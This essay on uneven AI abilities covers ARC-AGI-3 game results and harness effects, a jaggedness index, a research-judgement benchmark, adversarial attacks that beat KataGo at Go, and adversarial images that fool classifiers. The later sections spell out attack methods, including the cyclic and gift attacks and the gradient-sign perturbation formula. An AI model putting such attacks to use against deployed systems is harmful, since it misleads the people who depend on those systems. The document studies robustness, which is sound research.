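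ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays of these two models to find out why they failed. Most often, a model identified what an action did but not how it helped solve the game. In one game, Opus 4.7 identified by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and two moves later that another poured paint. It never combined these into a plan to rotate the container and then dip it to reproduce a target pattern. The models also mistook unfamiliar games for famous ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted moves on rules that didn't apply.

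The third kind of failure, clearing a level with a false theory of the game, bears most directly on prediction. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that clicking teleported the active character. The first level was forgiving enough that this didn't matter. The second required the player to push shapes into matching places, and the model kept clicking on targets and never recovered. Clearing a level was therefore weak evidence that Opus 4.7 had understood something about the game and would do reasonably well on the next level, which is what we usually assume when a person clears one.

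Scores rose very quickly in the second half of the year. The standard scores in the table come from the setup that ARC Prize uses to compare all companies' models. Where the table gives two scores, the higher one comes from a setup that also uses features built by the model's developer. The September figures are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and most of the later ones are from ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

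| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.2% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Many smaller models scored near the bottom on the games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scored 2.55%, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October. Both did much better on the older, static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3%. People take about five minutes to solve each of those puzzles, and a person who solved four out of five would probably get well past the tutorial in most of the games.

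Training on similar puzzles may explain part of this difference. In one run described in the technical report, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly named the colour that each number stood for in an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, although its prompt did not give the colour code. The foundation concluded that the model's training had included a good deal of ARC data. It thinks developers, deliberately or not, have trained models on so many puzzles of this type that the models no longer have to adapt much to a new one. If so, a high score on the still puzzles would be a poorer measure of learning unfamiliar rules for models than for people, which is a failure of construct validity.

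### What the test software discarded

A language model needs a *harness* to play a game. This is the software that controls what the model sees, remembers and may do during a test. The standard ARC-AGI-3 harness sends the model each frame of the game as text, receives the model's action and passes it to the game. ARC Prize kept the harness plain so that every company's model would play under the same conditions.

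OpenAI investigated after GPT-5.6 Sol's July score and found two problems with the harness. The model writes out private reasoning before each move, and the harness deleted that reasoning after the move. On the next turn the model could see its past actions and some short notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest messages whenever the record passed 175,000 characters. This is enough for about 40 frames of 4,096 cells each, and a long game has well over that number.

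OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, replaces an overlong conversation with a summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, the model solved all six levels.

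ARC Prize found a similar effect in September, when it tested GPT-6 Astra with its standard harness and with one that used OpenAI's features. Under the standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With OpenAI's features, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%. Even with reasoning switched off, the features raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. There should have been no private reasoning to keep in that case, so better handling of the game's history probably accounts for a good part of the improvement.

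### How much of the gap was ability

ARC Prize had reason to distrust elaborate harnesses. Before launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested them on the other public games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. The foundation believed that such a harness mostly measures the ingenuity of the people who built it, and that a truly general AI wouldn't need one.

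This is a good argument against a harness that contains strategies for the games. It is much weaker against OpenAI's two settings, which contain nothing about games and match how its customers normally use the model. The people in San Francisco also remembered, by default, what they had been thinking a moment earlier. By Firestone's standard of a species-fair comparison, a test that deletes a model's reasoning after every move puts a limit on the model that the people did not have.

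ARC Prize's better defence is that the model could have written down its theory of the game and its plan, because it was told in the prompt that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn. A person with a poor memory who left a notebook blank would deserve some of the blame. ARC Prize still maintains that a future general AI should be able to solve the games this way, and it now publishes both kinds of score.

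The test conditions seem to explain most of the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and people. On the public games, the two settings closed 25 points of the model's 35-percentage-point gap with the average tester. This comparison relies on OpenAI's own estimate of the human score, and OpenAI had an interest in the result. But ARC Prize's later tests of Astra make an effect of this size quite believable.

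The harness can't explain the whole rise, so the headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. With much the same two features, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3%, on easier games, where Astra scored 99.9%. Under the standard harness, the best OpenAI score rose from 0.43% to 7.8% and then to 62.7% within months. If the average tester gets 48% on the public games and less on the harder private ones, Astra had probably passed that tester even under the standard harness, which handicapped it.

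It is harder to say how much of the spring models' failure was due to the harness. The two Duke results for Opus 4.6 support different answers, since it apparently could play one game but lacked either the ability or the right help for the other. Some errors in the replays, such as mistaking a game for Breakout, look like poor reasoning and not just poor memory. But a model that has to reinterpret the game every turn has more chances to make such errors.

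ARC Prize had expected that even after models began finishing the games, they would still take more actions than people, because they would need much more trial and error. That forecast was also wrong. With OpenAI's features, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes in a compact code of its own, recording where things were and which moves to make in what order. However, the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 for 55 private games, or roughly $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game they attempted.

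The launch result is weak evidence of how often people and models differ on ordinary tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's account of the previous year's competition, states that every version of ARC is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". A benchmark with that aim will show a large gap as long as its designers can find tasks that people solve and models fail.

### Putting a number on jaggedness

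Researchers need to look at many abilities at once to find out whether AI systems are becoming more or less like people in their strengths and weaknesses. The consultant experiment gave jaggedness its name but did not provide a way to measure it. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a method for measuring it.

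They begin by expressing each of a model's scores relative to people. If x is the model's score on a task, μ is the human average and σ is the human standard deviation (a measure of how much people differ from each other), then the model's standardised score is

z = (x − μ) / σ

A z of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the average person. To stop one spectacular ability from dominating the result, Morris and colleagues clip z so that it can't go above 3 or below −3. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across all N tasks:

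J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

where z̄ is their average. A model that is equally far above or below people on every task gets a J of 0, which counts as perfectly smooth. J therefore measures how unevenly a model compares with people, and not how good it is.

Morris and colleagues work through an example using AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1, the oldest ARC-AGI set of static puzzles.

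| Model | AIME 2025 | z | ARC-AGI-1 | z | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6.24 (σ = 3.5) | 0 | 64.2% (σ = 22.8) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the mathematics score is (13.20 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99, and the puzzle score is (41 − 64.2)/22.8 = −1.02. Both scores are about 1.50 from their average, so J is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro improved on both tests, but much more on the puzzles, and its J is 0.91, which means its performance is more even across the two tests.

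The example only illustrates the method and doesn't show that Gemini became smoother in general. With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z scores. Replacing the puzzles with reading text in images, or mathematics with writing, could raise or lower J. If a model improved greatly on every task except these two, its J would stay the same.

J also depends on which people the models are compared with. The human scores in mathematics come from competition entrants, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts. Ordinary adults would probably get almost none of the questions right, so both models would presumably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics if compared with them. J would then be about 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro.

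Tests with a maximum score also create some artificial jaggedness. A model with full marks on both tests would have a z of 2.50 in mathematics and 1.57 on the puzzles, because people scored further from perfect in mathematics. Its J would be 0.47, even though it had no weakness on either test. This problem will grow as leading models approach full marks on more benchmarks.

Morris and colleagues suggest using a broader set of abilities, such as the ten to twenty categories in a leading theory of human cognition. They acknowledge that nobody has established whether tests of those categories predict practical performance in AI systems as they do in people. They also distinguish a model from the tools and interface around it. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games differ by 37 percentage points depending on that surrounding system.

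### Where the unevenness comes from

The best-known early observation of this kind is Moravec's paradox. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers needed relatively little computation for high-level reasoning but a great deal for perception, which people find effortless. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and evolution has made these skills so efficient that people don't notice how hard they are. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, so people are bad at it and find it impressive.

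Moravec's explanation fits the finding by Kelly and colleagues that leading models do better on short mathematical problems than on pictures. It is less useful for the ARC-AGI-3 games, where the models received each frame as text. The foundation argues from the Duke results that perception was not the obstacle, since Opus 4.6 could play at least one game very well from the same kind of input once it had a suitable harness. In the replays, the models mostly had trouble forming a theory and revising it.

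A newer explanation, from the technical report, is that reasoning models can automate a domain if the underlying model knows enough about it and answers can be checked exactly. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions, so developers can train models on them by rewarding correct answers. The report says that people's ability to reason, by contrast, is not bound by what they know about a domain. That is surely an exaggeration, since a chess master reasons much better about chess than about contract law, but people do seem to carry more over from one domain to another than models do.

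If this explanation is right, a model that proves a theorem may succeed because of training that has no equivalent for puzzle games. Morris and colleagues are more tentative about this cause. They suggest that training on checkable rewards may increase jaggedness and that more varied training text may reduce it, but leave both hypotheses for developers to test.

The explanation could also account for how quickly the gap closed. A game has a definite winning condition, so developers can train models on it. The foundation worried from the start that someone would build thousands of imitation games for this purpose. It kept most of its games private and made them unlike the public ones, so pure memorisation is unlikely to explain Astra's score. It is unclear from the score whether Astra learned to handle unfamiliar situations in general or only unfamiliar games of this type. ARC Prize calls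 the result a step change, but notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which much of the real world lacks.

### Tasks that nobody can check automatically

If models are uneven mainly because they are trained on tasks that a computer can mark, the largest gap in their performance should now be between those tasks and tasks that need judgement. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that this is happening, and described a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks.

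Reports on the leading models of November 2026 support the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capability. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had a similar impression of GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the perfect score on the games. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), he complains that it solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. People ordinarily expect an expert to understand the request before doing the difficult part.

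The average score on a benchmark can therefore be misleading for an organisation choosing a system. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) analyses this with an economic model in which a benchmark has one mix of tasks and each organisation has its own. A system does worse in use than on the benchmark exactly when the organisation's most common tasks are the ones it handles worst. Gans recommends that developers publish scores by type of task, so that buyers can weight them by their own mix of work.

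*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models judge research proposals. Experienced AI safety researchers scored proposals for experiments on a five-point scale, discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers felt strongly confident. For each pair, a model has to identify which proposal the researchers preferred.

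The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree on 77%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the leading models on tests of practical computer work. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. With so few pairs, the scores are uncertain by about ten points in each direction, so the ranking of the models means little.

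Judging proposals is hard for people too. Before the discussions, the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53%, and it reached 77% after Baig and colleagues selected the clearest cases. They based the selection on human confidence, which may favour people, because different cases could be clear to a model. There is also no independent proof that the preferred proposals were better. Fable 5 might sometimes be right when it disagrees with the researchers, but confirming this would require running the experiments.

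The conditions were unequal here too, though less so than in the games. Commenters on the forum LessWrong noted that Fable 5 wrote little reasoning in *TASTE* and could not search the web. One suggested having several copies of a model debate the proposals, as the researchers had done. Another estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, too little for anyone to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answer the same question, models seem to give too much weight to how closely each one answers it. A different prompt might correct that, which would mean that some of the gap in judgement also depends on how the test was run.

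## Go programs that beat champions and lose to a simple trick

An AI system can also be uneven within a single skill. KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, can beat champions. But in almost every game against an opponent that a novice could beat, it lost a large group of stones that an amateur would have saved. We wouldn't expect this of a person that strong, since nobody learns to beat champions without learning to see when a group is in danger.

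In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Much of the skill lies in judging early whether a group can survive, because a group down to its last liberty often can't be saved.

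### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, plays only Go and is not a language model. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. KataGo then searches through moves and replies, using the network to decide which lines to explore. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

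KataGo plays huge numbers of games against itself, and training on them adjusts its network to predict which moves the search will prefer and which side will win. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) estimated that, without search, the strongest network at the time was as good as a top-100 European player, and that with 128 or more visits it was better than any human.

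KataGo also seemed unlikely to have a glaring weakness for a theoretical reason: an idealised version of self-play provably arrives at a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real self-play has no such guarantee, but it seemed reasonable to hope that it had already exposed and corrected any mistake that was easy to punish.

### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary started with a random network and learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo. When it searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A random player would lose every game to a strong opponent, so the researchers first trained the adversary against an early version of KataGo, then moved on to later versions and let them search more.

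The first adversary won on something close to a technicality. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go, then passed too, which ended the game. Wang and colleagues patched KataGo to stop it from passing too early. They then trained a new adversary, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it found the cyclic attack.

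In a typical game, the adversary opens so badly that KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning passes 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary starts a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group is dead, meaning it can't avoid capture. KataGo's stones surround it and link up into a ring. From move 74 the adversary spends more than 100 moves surrounding the ring from the outside. The ring is then running short of liberties, the empty points next to its stones, but a simple move would still save it. Wang and colleagues think even someone who had played for only a few months might find that move. KataGo plays elsewhere, and after move 189 it has lost the ring and the game.

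In most of these games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, far more than KataGo needs to outplay any human. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which would take a high-end home computer over an hour per move.

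More search helped. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost and returned to the last position in each where it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of the ten positions. But an adversary trained against deeper search set traps that took longer to play out. In five positions from games at one million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

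People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a customised KataGo, the strongest program available at the time on a popular Go server. According to the team's page *Human games*, Pelrine also captured the ring in the remaining game, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would beat practically anyone.

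### Why the adversary was not a stronger player

Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, played two games against the cyclic adversary and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. So Wang beats the adversary, which beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who would certainly beat Wang.

Ordinary Go ratings can't describe a circle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats a novice, and the novice beats the adversary. Like the Ability Model in Dreyfuss and Raux's work, these ratings give each player a single number and predict that the player with the higher number will usually win. If the adversary had simply been better at Go than KataGo, it should have beaten the novice easily, so its wins must depend on something particular to KataGo.

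Two games are little evidence, and the adversary was at a disadvantage in both because it predicted the novice's moves as if they came from KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that it would have won with better predictions, since its attacks transferred poorly even between versions of KataGo. The way it plays supports their view, because it gives away most of the board to set a trap that beginners can see.

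Two other programs that outplay professionals, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, had the same weakness as KataGo. Without any further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. For comparison, one of the researchers calculates in the discussion under the LessWrong post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-rated human would rank among the top 250. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero by hand.

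### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded with adversarial training, which means training a system on examples of attacks. From December 2022, they started a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions that already contained rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested this defence and two others. Most of this team had also worked on the original attack.

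The extra positions stopped the original adversary from winning any games. But when the researchers retrained the adversary against the improved KataGo, it won 92% of games with only a slight variation on the old strategy. The retraining took 8% of the computing power that the defence had used. Later attacks were less effective when KataGo searched more, as the table shows. The figures come from Wang and colleagues, Tseng and colleagues, and the team's summary, *Beyond the Board*.

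| Network under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on rings | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on rings | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on rings | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more rings | Later cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
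| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic attack from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack, which doesn't involve rings, exploits a rule that forbids any move that would recreate an earlier board position. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. This gift looks harmless because KataGo could capture one stone back, but that capture would recreate an earlier position, so the rule forbids it, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. The mistake is odd because the network had trained under the rule and its input marks the moves that the rule forbids. Tseng and colleagues add that the gift would have gained KataGo nothing even without the rule.

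For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the latest KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat every earlier adversary, but the ninth still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, although its training used about a quarter as much computing power as KataGo's. Another adversary, trained separately, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. So the defence made KataGo harder to beat, mainly when it searched deeply.

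All the adversaries from the nine rounds built rings, which differed mainly in their size, their position and the stones inside them. People find these differences subtle, and someone who understands one ring can defend against the others about as easily. KataGo, however, apparently had to learn the variants more or less separately.

The third defence was to replace the convolutional networks used by KataGo and the other programs with a vision transformer. Each layer of a convolutional network passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. A transformer can relate distant points directly, so it might judge a large ring better. Tseng and colleagues trained one by self-play, and it won two of three games against professionals. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. At 65,536 visits, it lost 78% to an adversary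 that had been retrained against it.

### Why rings cause trouble

In the LessWrong discussion, Wu proposed an explanation for KataGo's weakness. A convolutional network has to count a group's liberties by passing messages from stone to stone. In effect, it carries a running count along the group and adds each stone's liberties in turn. This gives the right total for a group that branches like a tree, because every branch ends. In a ring, the messages can keep going round, so the network counts the same liberties two or three times and rates the group as much safer than it is.

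Wu had some evidence for this. KataGo stops misjudging a position if the position is edited to break the ring, even when the group inside is still surrounded. Large rings that are in danger probably occur in fewer than one in a thousand normal games, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a more complicated method that handles them. Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation was essentially right. Wu also mentions, in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, having seen other Go programs misjudge rings a couple of years earlier. The adversary was the first program to turn the error into a winning strategy.

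The transformer result shows that the weakness doesn't require convolution, and Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause. They acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might not have the weakness. I think part of Wu's explanation could still be right.

 A transformer could learn the same faulty count, because the faulty count gives the right answer in nearly every normal game.

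Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play. A program that only plays itself always faces an opponent with the same blind spots. If both sides treat rings as safe, neither attacks them, and the error doesn't lead to losses. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training a program of KataGo's strength against a varied set of opponents and then attacking it. A shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation, because in the nine-round defence 18% of KataGo's training games were against an adversary that built rings, and the next variation still beat it.

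Whatever the cause, the human reference lacked construct validity. To win at a high level, people need a general understanding of when groups are safe, and this covers rings. KataGo's way of judging groups is excellent in common positions but does not extend to rings, which are rare.

### Whether KataGo was "superhuman"

The title of the LessWrong post says that no Go program was superhuman, since strong human players could beat the best ones. Some commenters found this misleading because people had won with a strategy that another program had used a lot of computing power to discover. One commenter compared this to querying a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a weakness, and then claiming to have beaten Carlsen. Another replied that it is normal to use a computer to prepare for an opponent.

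The Carlsen comparison is hard to test, because nobody has trained an adversary against a frozen copy of a human champion to see how badly a person would do under the same treatment. A person can also change tactics after a strange defeat, whereas the copies of KataGo in these experiments did not learn between games. But these differences don't fully explain this particular mistake. Tseng and colleagues point out that it is easy to explain to novices how to defend against the cyclic attack, while KataGo kept losing to new versions of it even after training on many examples.

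Much of the disagreement goes away if average and worst-case ability are treated as different constructs. Let w(o) be the probability that KataGo beats opponent o. Then:

average ability = the mean of w(o) over the opponents it normally meets

worst-case ability = the lowest w(o) over all possible opponents

Ratings and matches against professionals measure average-case performance, and on that measure KataGo was superhuman. Testing against an adversary gives only an upper limit on worst-case performance, because nobody can try every possible opponent. The original adversary won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits, so KataGo's worst-case win rate at that setting was at most 2.7%. Tseng and colleagues also propose calling a program "human robust" if no opponent can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not. None of the defended programs met this standard.

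Whether average or worst-case ability matters more depends on the use. Someone who reviews ordinary games with KataGo will rarely see a dangerous ring, but average ability is little reassurance to anyone whose opponent is looking for weaknesses. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), the team's summary of the first attack, notes that some people had expected vulnerability to *adversarial inputs*, such as subtly altered images, to disappear once systems became capable enough. KataGo is a counterexample. It is less clear how common such gaps are, and Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

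### KataGo in 2026

In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match with a two-stone head start. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that the head start was worth about 18 points and that few people in Go had expected Shin to win. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. In the deciding game Shin avoided fights and held on to territory, so the match seems to have tested KataGo's ordinary strength and not its weakness against rings. Shin needed two extra stones to win the match by normal means, whereas Pelrine, who faced a different version of the program, could give it nine stones and still win with the cyclic attack.

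KataGo has since moved to transformers. Its first official release to support them came out a week after the match, the main training run began using them in August, and KataGo's training site now lists a transformer as its strongest network. The results from Tseng and colleagues are a reason not to assume that this fixed the problem, but their transformer had not trained on hand-made ring positions, and one that had might do better. The site's ratings can't show whether the problem is fixed, because they come entirely from games between KataGo networks, and an opponent with the same weakness would not expose it.

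## Images altered so that models misread them

The Go attacks relied on positions that a beginner could have handled. With photographs, researchers can mislead a program by making changes that people don't notice at all. Someone who recognises a bus in one photograph will also recognise it in a second that looks exactly the same, but a program that recognises objects about as accurately as people do may not.

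In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered that slightly altering an image can make an image-classifying network mislabel it. They chose an image and a wrong label, then used a computer to search for the smallest change that would make the network give the image that label. They succeeded with every image they tried, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. In one demonstration, they altered randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet, a leading network of the time, had classified correctly, and it then labelled every one an ostrich.

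Random changes of this size have almost no effect. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and about half of the digits still got the right label. Designed changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. These changes also caused errors in some networks they were not designed for, including networks trained on different images, so the errors were not just accidents of one network's training.

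*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the most famous example, a photograph of a panda altered so that GoogLeNet, a leading network, labelled it a gibbon. No brightness value changed by more than about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with simple arithmetic. A classifier could multiply each brightness value in a picture by a weight and add up the results, labelling the picture "panda" if the total is positive and "gibbon" if it is negative. For example, a picture might have 100,000 brightness values between 0 and 1, with every weight either +0.01 or −0.01 and a total of +3.

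Lowering each positively weighted value by 0.005 and raising each negatively weighted value by 0.005 changes the total by only −0.00005 per value. But there are 100,000 values, so the total falls by 5 to −2, and the classifier's answer is "gibbon".

If the direction of each change were random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the total would typically move by only about 0.016. This is why random noise is much less harmful than a designed change of the same size.

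In general, if w is the list of weights and η is the list of changes, the total for the altered picture is

w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

If an attacker can change each pixel value in an image by at most ε, they can change the model's weighted sum of those values by up to ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. The attacker can therefore change the sum more in a larger image, without making the change to any part of it more visible.

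A real network is not a single sum, but the same idea gives a quick way to attack one:

η = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J measures how wrong the network's answer is, given its settings θ, the image x and the correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓ J indicates, for each brightness value, whether raising it would make the answer more or less wrong. The method keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every value by ε in the direction that makes the answer more wrong. This takes one calculation, whereas Szegedy and colleagues needed a slow search.

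Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The change, a quarter of the range from white to black, is easy to see, but people can still read the altered digits without difficulty.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that large networks are open to the same attack as linear models because designers make them behave almost linearly so that they are easier to train. This would also explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools another, since networks trained on the same task tend to learn similar weights. When a deep network and a simple linear one both misread an altered digit, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

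The strict version of this explanation, that a network is exactly linear near an image, is false. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it and found that the original and altered images usually lie in different linear regions, and that the network's response bends more often between them than along a random direction. A looser version may still be right. A response made of many short linear pieces can still rise steadily, and the gradient-sign method would be unlikely to work so well unless the response built up in roughly this way.

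The arithmetic doesn't explain why networks give weight to patterns that people ignore. Goodfellow and colleagues thought the networks had failed to learn the real concepts, and compared them to a "Potemkin village" that looks convincing only from the usual viewpoints. Later work suggests these patterns often carry real information.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. For two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

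E[y × f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it still agrees after the worst change δ that the attacker may make:

E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict an image's label, but a small, deliberately chosen change to the image can stop it from doing so. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favour a tail or a pair of ears over a faint texture that predicts the label just as well.

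The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether non-robust features are enough to recognise objects. The researchers took a picture of a dog, for example, altered it very slightly so that an existing network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did this to a whole training set, so its labels looked wrong to people. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

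In one version, the researchers picked each new label at random. In the other, they gave every picture in a class the same wrong label, for instance labelling every dog "cat". The table shows accuracy on the ordinary photographs. CIFAR-10 is a collection of very small pictures in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet is a subset of a large photograph collection.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
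|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with one wrong label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A person who learned the classes from these pictures would do far worse. With random labels, they would learn nothing and get about 10% right on CIFAR-10 by guessing. In the other version, they would learn to call dogs "cats" and get almost everything wrong. The network got 43.7% right because the tiny changes contained patterns that go with cats in real photographs.

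Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, making a training set that kept mostly the features used by a network trained to resist attacks. A new network trained on this set in the ordinary way was accurate on normal photographs and fairly resistant to attack. This suggests that the weakness comes largely from the information in the pictures, and not only from the type of network or how it is trained.

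The result explains why human behaviour was a poor guide to the network's. People who recognise objects accurately also ignore faint noise, because they rely on features like shape, which faint noise doesn't change. A network can reach the same accuracy with different features, so its accuracy is not evidence that it will ignore the noise. This is a failure of construct validity, because the same score on the same photographs measured different abilities in people and in the network.

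Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that every altered image works this way, and they mention that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed adversarial images from which a new network could learn nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning flaws specific to one trained network.

Researchers also disagree about what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of things people do see, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. If so, the network's features are closer to what people see than the experiment suggests. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are generally useful, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good all-purpose descriptions of images from them alone. Neither objection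 changes the accuracies in the table, and a pattern can raise a classifier's score even if it is a poor basis for vision in general.

### Showing altered images to people for a fraction of a second

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested on 38 viewers whether images altered to mislead models also affect people. For several years, most researchers had assumed that they do not. The team designed each change to mislead ten networks at once, after blurring the networks' input to imitate the human eye. The changes were large enough to notice (32 or 40 steps on a 255-step brightness scale, depending on the test), but people with plenty of time still generally recognised the object.

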